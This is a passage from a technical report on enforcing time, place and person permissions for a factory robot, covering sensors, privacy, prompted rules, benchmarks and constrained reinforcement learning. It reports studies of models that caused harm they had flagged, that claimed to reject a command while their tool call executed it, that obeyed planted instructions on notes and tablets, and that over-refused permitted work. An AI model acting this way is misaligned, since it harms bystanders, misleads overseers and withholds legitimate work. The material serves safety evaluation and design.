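A low miss rate can also be misleading if the robot achieves it by stopping too often. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) discusses an earlier laboratory test in which a robot's stopping rule missed no dangers but gave false alarms in 65 percent of images. The rule ignored how far away the person was, which alone could explain both figures. The paper recommends reporting missed dangers per event as well as per image, and separating cases in which the detector saw nobody from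 those in which it misjudged a position. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) adds a monitor that tries to recognize when a detector has missed someone, but the monitor can also be wrong.

Some learned detectors already have safety certificates. Invanta announced in *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) that its AI camera sensor, which stops a machine when a person enters a critical zone, had reached safety integrity level (SIL) 1. This is the lowest of four levels in IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. SIL 1 covers the same range of failure rates as PL b and c, so it falls short of PL d, the default for holding a robot to reduced speed.

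Guidance on using AI in safety functions is incomplete. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) notes that the behavior of learned functions is hard to explain and their performance is hard to guarantee. It covers possible remedies, including redundancy and a supervising function that keeps the system within safe limits. As a technical report, it provides information but sets no requirements.

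Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to set them. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, its scope covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI systems, and AI used to design safety functions. The comment period on a committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026. That month, Kurzidem and colleagues wrote that the specification wasn't yet usable, and they borrowed their development process from a standard for road vehicles.

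Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, described the resulting dilemma in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025). An engineer who uses AI in a safety function today would have to explain after an accident why they took the risk, but one day an engineer might have to explain why they didn't use it. For now, the factory could let a certified scanner stop the robot near people and use learned detection as an extra check before the robot enters a room. If the camera missed someone in the solvent store, the robot would break the owner's rule but would probably still stop before hitting them.

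### What a second sensor adds

Miss rates are easier to judge when they are given per whole visit. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) similarly counts misses per taxi operation, allowing a system that detects signs while an aircraft taxis fewer than two missed signs in 10,000 operations.

Suppose the robot goes to the solvent store four times per night shift while somebody is inside. If its sensor misses the person on 1 percent of visits, the robot will make an average of 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 wrong entries per shift, or one every 25 shifts. That is more than once a month if the factory runs every night.

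The robot could use a second sensor with the same miss rate and enter only if both report an empty room. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) explains that the chance of two independent sensors both failing is the square of the chance that one fails. Here it is 0.01² = 0.0001 per visit, which gives one wrong entry in 2,500 shifts, or nearly seven years.

Sensors often fail for the same reason, though. Suppose a tenth of each sensor's misses are shared, perhaps because the person is behind the drums and out of sight of both:

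P(both miss) = 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001081

With four visits per shift, this gives one wrong entry in about 230 shifts, or less than eight months. More than 90% of the remaining errors are shared misses. Eliminating the errors where both sensors happen to fail independently would improve the rate only to one in 250 shifts. Moving the drums, or placing one sensor where it can see behind them, would help more than buying better versions of both sensors.

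*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found that neural networks can't be assumed to fail independently, even when they use different sources of data. Using different types of sensor helps with some problems, such as sunlight that blinds a camera but doesn't affect radar. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that software faults can freeze or delay sensor data before the system combines it. If the last image before a freeze shows an empty solvent store, the room will still look empty to the robot after someone enters.

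### When the robot doesn't know

"Nobody detected" is usually weaker evidence than "somebody detected". One clear sighting shows that a room is occupied, but sensors can show that it is empty only if they cover all of it and miss nobody.

Suppose the solvent store is occupied half the time, and its detector misses people in 25 percent of checks when the room is occupied and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of checks when it is empty. The detector is right about 99 percent of the time when it reports somebody, but only about 80 percent of the time when it reports nobody. A blocked or disconnected sensor may also detect nobody, so the system needs evidence that the sensor is working before it accepts that result.

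The software should therefore record presence as "yes", "no" or "unknown". A reading becomes "unknown" when it is too old, part of the area is out of view, or sensors disagree and the conflict can't be resolved. Since a permission should apply only when its conditions are established, the solvent-store rule should treat "unknown" as occupied and the parts-cage rule should treat it as absent.

The sensor software shouldn't decide how to treat an uncertain reading, because two rules may need opposite answers about the same person. If the robot detects someone beside the cage but can't identify them, it should slow down because a person is there, and keep the cage shut because it can't confirm that the person is a supervisor. If the sensor software had reduced the reading to "present" or "absent", one of those decisions would be wrong. The robot should also treat an unknown time as outside the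 permitted hours, and an uncertain position as possibly inside a forbidden zone.

If the camera often loses sight of part of the solvent store, this caution will repeatedly leave the robot waiting outside an empty room, and staff will be tempted to bypass the check. Better camera coverage would solve that without weakening the rule.

### Identifying people at work

Only the parts-cage rule depends on who somebody is, so the factory has no reason to run face recognition in the aisle, the solvent store or the break room. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, with less work on social and ethical questions such as data protection.

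Workers can lose privacy even if the system never records a name. A badge that reports its position all day shows how long its wearer spends in the break room, and a manager could use this for purposes unrelated to robots. Kindermann mentions research that used Wi-Fi routers to detect people who weren't carrying any device. Such a system might find the worker behind the drums, but employees couldn't avoid it by putting down a badge or phone.

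EU data protection law requires employers to collect only the personal data they need for a given purpose, and it gives special protection to biometric data used to identify someone, such as face measurements. Asking employees for consent may not be enough, since they may not feel free to refuse.

At the cage, the robot needs only a yes or no on whether the authorized supervisor is in the marked area. The shift office could keep the supervisor's name on file and issue a badge carrying only a temporary credential for the role. A short-range reader would check the credential and send the robot the answer. To prevent use by anyone else, the badge could check the wearer's fingerprint on its own chip, so that the fingerprint data never leave it. A sensor covering the marked area would still have to confirm that somebody is standing there throughout.

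If the owner accepts any supervisor on duty, a cryptographic credential can prove that the wearer is a supervisor without revealing which one. This gives little privacy when only one supervisor is on shift, because anyone with the rota can work out the name. The owner may also want to know who was at the cage if parts go missing. The cage's log could store a credential number while the shift office keeps the matching name, with a rule against combining the two except during an investigation.

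A robot that uses its camera to check for people in the break room has to view the room before it knows whether it may record. It could process the images without storing them, but employees would have to trust that it did so. A door counter or an ultrasonic sensor could detect people without taking pictures.

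## How well robot foundation models follow permissions they are told

Once the robot has reliable facts about place, time and people, it needs a way to apply the four rules to its actions. The cheapest option is to write the rules in plain language in the model's instructions and rely on the model to obey them. This requires no new hardware, and the owner can change a rule by editing a sentence.

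### From a request to a movement

Suppose a worker asks for a can of thinner at 21:50, and the robot runs on a two-model system like Google DeepMind's. The planning model receives the request along with camera images. Google's planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, accepts text, images, video and audio but produces only text, according to its model card (Google DeepMind, 2026). Some of that text is spoken to the worker, and the rest is calls to tools, such as a command to the navigation software to drive to the solvent store.

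When the robot reaches the shelf, the planning model sends the VLA a short instruction such as "pick up the can". The VLA uses the instruction and the current camera images to produce commands for the arm, then produces the next commands using new images. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that some VLAs predict movements as a series of tokens, much as a chatbot predicts words, and others predict a short burst of continuous movement.

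Meanwhile, the planning model checks progress and decides whether to continue, switch tools or try something else. In *VoLo* (2026), a system of this kind, it checks about every five seconds. In that time the factory robot could drive five metres at full speed, and a person could walk eight. A colleague could step into the solvent store and meet the robot before the next check.

The owner could put a permission into this process at several points:

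| Where the rule goes | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions that apply to every job) | "Enter the solvent store only from 22:00 to 06:00, and only when it is empty." | The model must remember to apply it at each step |
| Constitution (a list of general principles) | "Ask a supervisor when a situation is unclear." | Too general to settle whether 21:50 is allowed |
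| Task text | "Fetch some thinner, but stay out of the store until 22:00." | The worker has to know the rule |
| Map | Store labelled "closed until 22:00" | Somebody or something must update the label |
| Tool description | "Don't use this tool to drive into the store before 22:00." | Doesn't cover other tools, such as one that reaches through the door |

A model can't apply a time-based rule without the current time, so the software around it has to supply such context along with the rule. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* describes a system that measures the free space in four directions and gives the planning model those figures before each decision. A factory could add the time, the robot's zone and whether each room is occupied, empty or unknown.

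Giving the rule directly to the VLA is less promising. The ready-made VLAs that Chang and colleagues tested had been trained on at most 40 short tasks, with a vocabulary of about 70 words and no examples of refusal. They probably could not interpret a condition about the time of day.

### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmarks

Google DeepMind's AutoRT, announced in January 2024, was an early system with a written robot constitution. The constitution was a set of rules in the prompt of a language model that proposed tasks for a fleet of robots in office buildings. Some rules echoed the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which begin with a ban on harming humans. Others ruled out tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. Google also kept conventional safeguards, including a human supervisor with a switch to turn the robots off.

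The next year, *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether models recognize danger. The benchmark draws on hospital injury reports and images of real scenes, and contains 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. Its main score is the alignment rate, the share of a model's yes-or-no safety judgements that match people's.

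The same work used AI to write constitutions and then amend them automatically. Sermanet and colleagues report that amendment raised the alignment rate of one generated constitution from 68.7 to 80.6 percent. The best result with a generated constitution was 84.3 percent, higher than with human-written constitutions or none. This suggests that wording matters a good deal, but even the best result failed to match people's judgments about one time in six.

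Some later constitutions are long, such as the 63 numbered rules that *Refusals That Bend* (2026) gives a robot planner. One rule tells the robot to prioritize safety around people and flammable materials, and another tells it to seek clarification from a human supervisor in an ambiguous or potentially harmful situation. Both are sensible in a solvent store, but the model has to be told that the store opens at 22:00, because the owner chose that hour and common sense can't supply it. A high ASIMOV score is therefore weak evidence that a robot will follow the owner's rules, because the benchmark mostly tests common sense about harm.

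### What Google reports about its models

*Gemini Robotics* (2025), the first technical report on Google's robot models, says the company trained its planning model on ASIMOV-style questions. This model performed about as well on the ASIMOV benchmark as the general-purpose Gemini 2.0 Flash. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes models that reason about safety before they act, backed by separate low-level systems such as collision avoidance. It also introduces ASIMOV-2.0, which adds video and questions about physical constraints.

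All of these tests grade answers rather than actions. In July 2026 Google added ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a planning model as it directs a VLA. According to Parada, it measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. This test is closer to what the factory needs because the planning model's tool calls determine where the robot goes.

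Google says ER 2 outperforms its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. According to Hansen and Xu, ER 2 stopped a humanoid robot when someone was close and let it resume only when the area was clear. However, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which predates ER 2, says that the ability of the company's models to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

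In the model card for its on-device VLA, Google DeepMind (2026) recommends combining the VLA with a planning model for judgements about meaning, low-level controllers for collision-free movement, and safety functions designed for the particular robot. Google evaluated the VLA mainly on stationary two-armed robots, and the card excludes the risks of mobile robots, such as the factory's two-armed robot on wheels.

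A model that always stopped near people would cause the same problem at the parts cage as distance monitoring, because the rule there requires the supervisor to be close by.

### Recognizing a danger and then causing it

General-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI can now control robot arms through software tools. In an independent test, Chang and colleagues put twelve such models in charge of a simulated arm in 91 hazardous household scenes. In one, the model is told to close a microwave while a cat is in the path of the door. None of the tasks could be completed safely, so the right response was to refuse.

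The researchers also showed each model the same scenes and instructions without letting it control the robot, and asked whether carrying out the instruction would be risky. Most models were much better at answering this question than at acting on the answer:

| Model | Judged the instruction risky | Refused when in control | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93% | 72% | 26% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88% | 72% | 24% |
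| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 57% | 39% |
| Grok 4.7 | 93% | 25% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96% | 13% | 63% |

(In the remaining runs, the model failed at the task for some other reason.)

Part of the gap probably arises because the question itself draws attention to danger. In 49 percent of the harmful runs, the notes the model wrote while acting either didn't mention the person, animal or object at risk or didn't describe the hazard as dangerous. In another 16 percent, the model noticed a danger, tried to work around it and caused harm anyway. For example, GPT-6 Astra planned to keep clear of the cat but still hit it with the door.

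Asking the models to write down their reasoning before acting made almost no difference. Reminding them that the people and animals in the images were living beings cut the harm rate across all twelve models from 37 to 30 percent. Harm was less common when the original instruction made the danger obvious (25 percent of runs) than when only the image showed it (50 percent). That is some reason to put the relevant condition in the text of each step instead of relying on the model to detect it in the image.

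The system prompt didn't mention safety, so these figures don't measure how well the models obey stated rules. The models also ran at a low reasoning setting. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a high reasoning setting and a different mix of 92 simulated tasks, many of which had a safe solution. GPT-6 Astra caused harm or came close to it in 11 percent of those runs, and Gemini 4 Argon in 9 percent. GPT-6 Luna's rate was still 61 percent.

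Zhu and colleagues then gave the planning models a written safety policy and added separate checks on their actions. On tasks that called for outright refusal, the first check stopped about half of the unsafe requests, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, with the policy in their prompts, refused the rest. This suggests strong models can follow a written policy well, though Gemini 4 Argon appeared to ignore it in some runs. Weaker set-ups do worse, and *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a test in which robot agents told to avoid obstacles still displaced them in most episodes.

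### A speed rule in the system prompt

Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) ran the closest test of the factory's aisle rule in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* They wrote five rules into the system prompt of models that controlled a humanoid robot through tools. One rule capped the robot's speed at 30 percent when a person was less than a metre away, and another stopped it at less than half a metre. The other three covered a disconnected camera, a low battery and the edge of the workspace. Each session had 100 operator commands, with made-up sensor readings that triggered the rules at set points. Some commands pushed the model to break a rule, such as "ignore the slow speed and just move there".

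Over five sessions with the full conversation in context, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke no rules, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke them 4 times, GPT-4o-mini 19 times and the open model qwen3:8b 156 times. All four are small models from 2025 or earlier, so the counts are weak evidence about current models, and the kinds of mistakes they made are more useful.

In one case, a person was 0.6 metres away and the operator asked for 50 percent speed. GPT-4o-mini checked the sensors and wrote that it was rejecting the command, but its tool call moved the robot forward at that speed. Anyone reading the conversation would have thought the rule had worked, so a factory checking whether its robot obeys should look at the commands the robot receives as well as what the model writes.

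The models also had trouble with a rule that required them to reduce the requested speed. If somebody is 0.8 metres away and the operator asks for 60 percent speed, the robot should move at 30 percent. Each session contained 17 chances to do this. With the full conversation in view, Gemini 2.5 Flash did so fewer than twice per session on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 never did it in three sessions, but did it 13 to 15 times in the other two. More often, the models refused to move.

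### Forgetting conditions during a long job

GPT-4o-mini sometimes kept refusing to move for up to eight commands after the camera was reconnected, as if it were still disconnected. Moving when it should refuse would be a worse error in the solvent store, where a robot might rely on an outdated reading that the room was empty.

Developers often limit how much of a long conversation a model processes, partly to save money. Bajrami and colleagues tried keeping only the 20 most recent messages and a summary, with the rules still in the prompt. This removed a lot of outdated information, and mistakes such as skipped sensor checks and needless refusals fell by 42 to 57 percent in the three commercial models. But GPT-4o-mini's rule violations rose from 3.8 to 7.2 per session. The researchers think this happened because the shorter history no longer included the early exchanges that had established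 a pattern of checking every sensor.

Zhu and colleagues ran much shorter tests, in which current models rarely forgot conditions. They recorded two such failures, not counting those of the two weakest models. In one, Claude Opus 5.5 put a pear on a plate even though the user had mentioned a pear allergy in the previous round.

Storing a rule also doesn't help if the part of the system that needs it never receives it. *VoLo*'s progress monitor gets the current view, the current step and recent decisions, and the system consults its fuller memory only when it plans. If the 06:00 limit were stored only in that memory, a robot that started a long job in the store at 05:50 might not check the limit again until the job was done.

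### Taking orders from the wrong source

A planning model receives the owner's rules, the worker's request and the text on a sign in one long input. It may therefore treat a note taped to a parts cage as an order.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether notes and screens could get the robot to do something harmful. Excluding GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7, the attacks succeeded only once, when GPT-6.1 Sol picked up a knife instead of the ketchup because of a message on a tablet. Other results are much less reassuring. The planners in the study by Chepuri and Srivastava followed planted changes to their mission in 109 of 240 trials. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that 82 to 91 percent of planted instructions succeeded against GPT-6-series models running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and that the models never refused. The tests used different attacks, so the rates can't be compared directly,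 but a model that ignores a crude note may still follow a better one.

Bystanders are harder to test because they often have a legitimate say in some matters. A colleague in the break room can tell the robot to move out of the way but can't give it permission to film. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models as household robots over simulated weeks in which residents talk and react to the robot. All the leading models succeeded least often in the episodes about managing several people, especially when residents wanted conflicting things.

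### Refusing permitted work

In a simulated version of the test by Bajrami and colleagues, the larger open model qwen3:30b committed no violations but flatly refused 62 percent of commands. Zhu and colleagues similarly found that the Dream API, a commercial robot-control service, caused no harm in 39 runs but safely completed only 28 percent of them.

Current general-purpose models can be too cautious when a real person is present. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon never safely completed two of Zhu and colleagues' physical tasks, moving a cleaver around a hand and passing somebody a small knife. In many attempts the robot didn't begin the required movement, although GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had rarely declined such tasks in simulation. Each task was run only once in each set-up, and a cage door is less alarming than a cleaver. Still, the parts-cage rule should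 be tested with a real supervisor present, because a robot that opens the door in simulation may not do so in the factory.

### Changing only the place, the hour or the people

The most direct test of the solvent-store rule would give a robot the same request and images twice, with the clock at 21:50 and then at 22:05. A robot that entered both times would be ignoring the hour, and one that refused both times would be too cautious. Similar tests could compare an empty room with an occupied one, or the supervisor with a stranger at the cage. No published robot test appears to change only one of these facts and check whether the robot's behaviour changes.

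*SudoBench* (2026) tests a software agent by asking it twice to carry out the action items in a memo. The memo's text is identical both times, but a header shows a verified author in one version and an unverified author in the other. The agent should send the requested file only when the author is verified.

*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) found that agents sometimes looked at data before confirming that they were allowed to. GPT-6.2 Astra did this in about 14 percent of runs on tasks with restricted access, but never when given a checklist. A robot would make the same mistake if it drove into the solvent store to find out whether anyone was inside.

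Several robot tests come close to measuring whether models follow permissions they are told. Chang and colleagues included 12 harmless scenes, such as a microwave with no cat near the door, which show whether a model can do the task when nothing is at risk. But the scenes vary the danger rather than what the robot is permitted to do. *LUDIUS* gives the robot a clock, its current room and a set of house rules, and one group of episodes tests whether it follows norms it has been told. But the episodes aren't matched pairs, so a failure doesn't show whether the model overlooked the time, the room or something else. *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (2026) tracks authorization checks and changes in who is listening, in settings such as shops and restaurants. It also scores goals and methods separately, so a robot can get credit for finding a permitted way to do a permitted job.

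SafeAgentBench, an earlier and widely cited test, has agents carry out tasks in simulated homes. Its instructions state the harm openly, so it is better at testing whether a robot refuses a dangerous order than whether it notices that a task is not allowed at that hour. EmbodiedGovBench is more relevant because it measures how often a system uses abilities that are restricted at that moment and how often it gets around a block. It also measures whether rules still hold after a software update or a move to a new site, and how quickly a human can take over. However, it assesses the whole system, so a good score could come from software that blocks forbidden actions rather than from the model following the rules itself.

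### How far to rely on the model

The best reason to rely on a model is that it can handle situations nobody wrote a rule for. Bajrami and colleagues give the example of not handing somebody a tool blade-first, which is hard to express as a sensor threshold. A capable model might also avoid waiting for 22:00 in front of the fire exit. When it is unclear whether the store is empty, the model can have the robot look from a better angle or ask someone, as *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends. Telling the model the rules also improves its plans. If it has been told that the store is closed, it can suggest the trolley in the aisle straight away instead of sending the robot to a door it isn't allowed to open.

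Unlike the fire exit, the owner's four rules come down to facts such as the time and whether a room is empty, which ordinary software can check once somebody has defined the zones and distances. A model's judgement adds little here and introduces errors that ordinary software wouldn't make. GPT-4o-mini committed 0, 6, 0, 13 and 0 violations in five identical sessions, so an owner who saw only the first would have had no warning of the fourth. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed every rule for 500 commands, then broke one in the next 500 when it had a shorter history to work from.

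The commercial models in that study also typically took about four to six seconds to respond to a command, far too slow to stop for somebody who steps in front of the robot. Newer models are more capable and may be faster, but they still read signs, screens and strangers' remarks. Wei and Xiong argue that this is a reason to set an agent's authority outside the model, where nothing it reads can change the limits. For the factory, it makes sense to put all four rules in the planning model's prompt because they will improve its plans, but the prompt shouldn't be the only thing keeping the robot out of the solvent store at 21:50.

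## Training a robot model to comply

Unlike a prompt, training changes the model's weights, so a trained robot might stay out of the solvent store at 21:50 because it has practised doing so, and not only because its prompt forbids it to enter. The practice probably has to involve controlling a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) compared how often models refused harmful requests in text and when controlling a two-armed robot. Two models that refused 76 and 100 percent of the text requests refused none in their 201 trials on the real robot.

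### Demonstrations that record the context

VLAs usually learn their movements from demonstrations, as the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes. Often someone steers the robot through a task, and the model learns to reproduce the movements from the camera images and the instruction. To teach permissions, a team should also record the zone, the local time and who was present, and give the model the same information when the robot is in use. Without the time, a VLA can at best learn from cues that tend to vary with it, such as whether it is dark outside.

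Demonstrations of permitted work teach a robot model how to make a movement but not when the movement is forbidden. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained four VLAs only on harmless tasks, then gave them dangerous tasks that needed much the same movements, such as pushing an object into a power socket instead of a harmless slot. As the models got better at the harmless tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. On a real robot arm, the model π0 completed 46 percent of the harmless tasks and 39.6 percent of the dangerous ones. A robot that has seen only successful trips to the solvent store would presumably also make the trip at 21:50, when it isn't permitted.

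### Pairs that differ in one fact

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues added demonstrations of refusal, in which the robot starts the task, approaches the object and returns to its starting pose before harm becomes hard to avoid. They mixed refusals and harmless tasks in equal numbers. On the real arm, the completion rate for dangerous tasks fell from 39.6 to 0.4 percent, while the rate for harmless tasks stayed about level at 47.4 percent. In simulation, the π0 model still completed 4 percent of the dangerous tasks, mostly where the harmless and dangerous versions were easy to confuse, such as handing a baby a safe or an unsafe object.

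Those pairs differ in the object and the wording of the instruction. The solvent store is a harder case because the request, the can and the doorway stay the same, and only the time or the people change. *CAST* (2025) generates related data by keeping the robot's view and pairing it with a different instruction and a new ending to the movement. To train a permission, the team would keep both the view and the instruction and change one fact about the context.

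A small training set for the solvent-store rule might look like this. In every row, a worker has asked for a can of thinner from the store, and the trip takes five minutes.

| Local time | Store | Outside | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | Empty | Light | Stay out and offer the can on the trolley |
| 17:30 | Empty | Dark | Stay out and offer the can on the trolley |
| 21:58 | Empty | Dark | Wait outside |
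| 22:02 | Empty | Dark | Enter |
| 22:02 | Occupied | Dark | Wait outside |
| 22:02 | Unknown, camera partly blocked | Dark | Wait and ask someone to check |
| 05:40 | Empty | Light | Enter |
| 05:58 | Empty | Light | Stay out, because the trip would end after 06:00 |

The cases at 21:58 and 22:02 matter because a model trained only on cases at noon and midnight could place the opening time anywhere in between. The three cases at 22:02 differ only in the information the robot has about the room. A real training set would repeat each case with different robot positions, requests and camera views. The rule set already contains the conditions, so it can label most of these automatically.

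### "Dark means allowed"

A model can get nearly all its training examples right without learning the intended rule. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes *shortcut learning* as relying on a pattern that is easier to learn but fails when conditions change.

Suppose the factory has 1,000 recordings, all with an empty store. In 480 the robot enters on a dark night, and in 490 it stays out in daylight. Another 20 show it entering during permitted hours when it is light outside, and 10 show it staying out on a dark afternoon. The shortcut "dark means allowed" gives the right answer in 970 recordings, or 97 percent. In Germany in December, a robot using this shortcut would enter the store about five hours early.

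Another 10,000 recordings of dark nights would raise the shortcut's score to 99.7 percent. As *When Listening Becomes Easier* points out, more data helps only if it adds the relevant variation, here dark afternoons and light mornings. A test with equal numbers of all four combinations would expose the shortcut, which would score only 50 percent.

Robot models do rely on incidental patterns in their training data. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) found that vision-language-action models given new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes often repeated the movements they had learned there. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) traced shortcuts to a lack of variety within each set of recordings and large differences between sets. If a team recorded every permitted entry at one factory and every refusal at another, the model might learn to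 decide by the building instead of by whether entry is permitted.

### Scoring the robot's attempts

After the demonstrations, the team can train the model further with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries actions and training makes the ones that earn more reward more likely. The team also needs a score for violations. For the solvent store, a simulator tracks the time and everyone's position, so a few lines of code can give each violation a score of 1.

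Vaguer rules, such as not getting in people's way, may need a judge. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) uses a vision-language model to score images against a written list of questions. For a moving robot, these include how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room there is to manoeuvre. The model scores each from 0 to 1, and fixed weights combine the scores into a total out of 19. The researchers then calibrate the totals against a record of whether anything unsafe happened during the run.

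Graded scores give the model more to learn from than a label of "collision" or "no collision", but they don't always make it more compliant. With graded scores, a simulated wheeled robot succeeded in 54 percent of runs instead of 31 percent, but its average violation cost rose from 2.8 to 6.9. A judge that gets only an image also can't distinguish 21:58 from 22:02.

### A budget for violations

*Constrained reinforcement learning* maximizes reward while keeping the average cost of violations within a budget:

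maximize J_r(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r_t] subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c_t] ≤ b

Here π is the model's way of choosing actions, r_t is the reward at step *t*, c_t is the cost of any violation at that step, and b is the budget. E means the average over many runs, and γ, which is at most 1, can give later steps less weight.

The usual way to solve this is to combine the two goals into one score, J_r − λ(J_c − b). The *multiplier* λ sets how heavily violations count. Training alternates between improving the model under the current λ and updating λ:

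λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c − b))

λ rises when violations exceed the budget, which penalizes them more heavily, and drops when they fall below it, which makes the task count for more. With a step size α of 0.035 and a budget of 2.3, an average cost of 12.3 raises λ by 0.35, while an average cost of 1.3 lowers it by 0.035.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, used this method to train a VLA in simulated homes. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. The violations were physical hazards:

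- getting stuck or colliding in tight corners
- hitting obstacles that it had seen earlier but that were now out of view
- damaging fragile items near the target
- knocking down precariously placed objects
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove

The budget was 20 percent of the cost of the same kind of model trained only to succeed. The table gives each method's success rate, followed by its average violation cost per task.

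| Training | Find | Pick up | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 82.2%, 12.36 | 91.2%, 7.08 | 60.5%, 43.36 |
| Violations subtracted from the reward | 75.0%, 4.76 | 91.8%, 7.50 | 45.0%, 18.19 |
| Budget and multiplier | 86.5%, 1.85 | 92.8%, 0.37 | 63.7%, 8.08 |

Compared with training for success only, the budget reduced the total cost across the three tasks by about 84 percent without lowering success. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model in single rooms without the deliberately hazardous features, its cost on the finding task was 5.01 instead of 1.85, and its success rate fell to 64.5 percent.

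Even the best model had almost two violations per search, which no owner would accept for the solvent store. The training also set a single budget for the total cost of all five hazards. Touching dangerous equipment is the hazard most like entering a forbidden zone, and its cost was 0.065 with the budget and 0.020 with training for success only. Both figures are small and the difference may be chance, but a shared budget lets compliance with one rule get worse while the total improves, so each permission should have its own budget.

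Zhang and colleagues also ran the trained model on a real two-armed robot. They report that it avoided obstacles while picking things up, but give no success or violation rates.

### Stronger methods from 2026

Tayal and Nambi train a second network to estimate whether the robot can still avoid a violation from where it is. If it can, training rewards only progress on the task; otherwise, it rewards only getting back to safety. This could suit time limits, because a robot with five minutes of work left in the solvent store at 05:58 hasn't broken the rule yet but is about to.

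Across five simulated tests, this method had a 57 percent lower violation cost than SafeVLA, and the share of tasks completed without any violation rose by an average of 13 percentage points. In one test, that share fell from 54 to 33 percent when the researchers used the same estimate as an ordinary penalty instead of switching between the two goals, so the switch accounts for much of the gain there.

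*SafeDojo* (2026) moves the practice into a *world model*, a network that predicts what the camera would show after each movement, so the robot can make mistakes in training without hitting anything. In a simulated tabletop test, a robot trained this way completed 53 percent of tasks without a collision, compared with 45 percent for one trained with SafeVLA's method. When the obstacles were in places that neither robot had encountered in training, both scored about 50 percent.

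On real robot arms, *SafeDojo* completed 70 percent of runs across five tasks without a collision, although there were few trials. It met its budget only on the collisions its own networks predicted, which doesn't establish that the real robot stays within that budget. Neither SafeVLA nor these two successors trained a robot on permissions that depend on the hour or a named person.

### What 0.01 violations per task allows

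At 500 tasks a day, a limit of 0.01 violations per task allows five violations a day, or about 1,800 a year. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) set limits of 0.01 in a simple grid world where an agent had to avoid lava and a low battery. Under their preferred method, violations rose towards the limit during training because the penalty weight, λ, fell whenever violations were below it.

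The average can also hide a high violation rate for a particular rule. Suppose only 20 of the 500 daily tasks give the robot a reason to enter the solvent store before 22:00. If all five violations occur there, the robot breaks the rule on a quarter of those tasks and still meets its budget. For each rule, the team should divide the number of violations by the number of opportunities to break it.

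Meeting a limit in training also doesn't guarantee that a model will meet it in new situations. Girgis and colleagues trained a driving model with the limit that its planned routes could leave the drivable area in at most 1 percent of scenes. On a test of difficult real scenes, its routes left the area in about 7 percent.

If the budget is set to zero, λ can never fall, because the cost can't be less than zero. Every violation during training raises λ and makes caution more valuable, so the model may end up refusing work it is allowed to do.

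### Penalties and blocked actions

A fixed penalty also allows some violations, but less explicitly. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for fetching a can and loses P points if somebody was in the store. If waiting earns nothing, entering gives a higher expected score whenever the chance that the store is occupied is below 10/P. That threshold is 50 percent for a penalty of 20 points and 1 percent for a penalty of 1,000. By setting the penalty, the team chooses an acceptable risk, perhaps without realizing it.

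In training, a "hard" constraint can mean that any violation reduces the reward for the whole run to zero. Girgis and colleagues found that this worked worse than budgets in their driving test, scoring 0.61 overall compared with 0.77. A run with one violation earned the same as a run with several, so the model got little information about how to improve.

The other approach is to remove forbidden actions from the model's choices. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) does this with software agents for clinical work, which choose only from the actions available in the current state. A simulator could similarly keep the robot's wheels from crossing the solvent store's threshold before 22:00. This prevents violations during practice, but the model may never learn to avoid the door, because the simulator always stops it. A small penalty for each blocked attempt would push it toward plans that follow the rule.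 The factory would still need to block forbidden actions when the robot is at work.

### Refusing permitted work

*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test for software agents, defines *over-refusal* as refusing a legitimate, safe action without a valid reason in the rules or the situation. A high penalty, a zero budget or too many examples of refusal could cause over-refusal, so the team has to test permitted tasks as well as forbidden ones.

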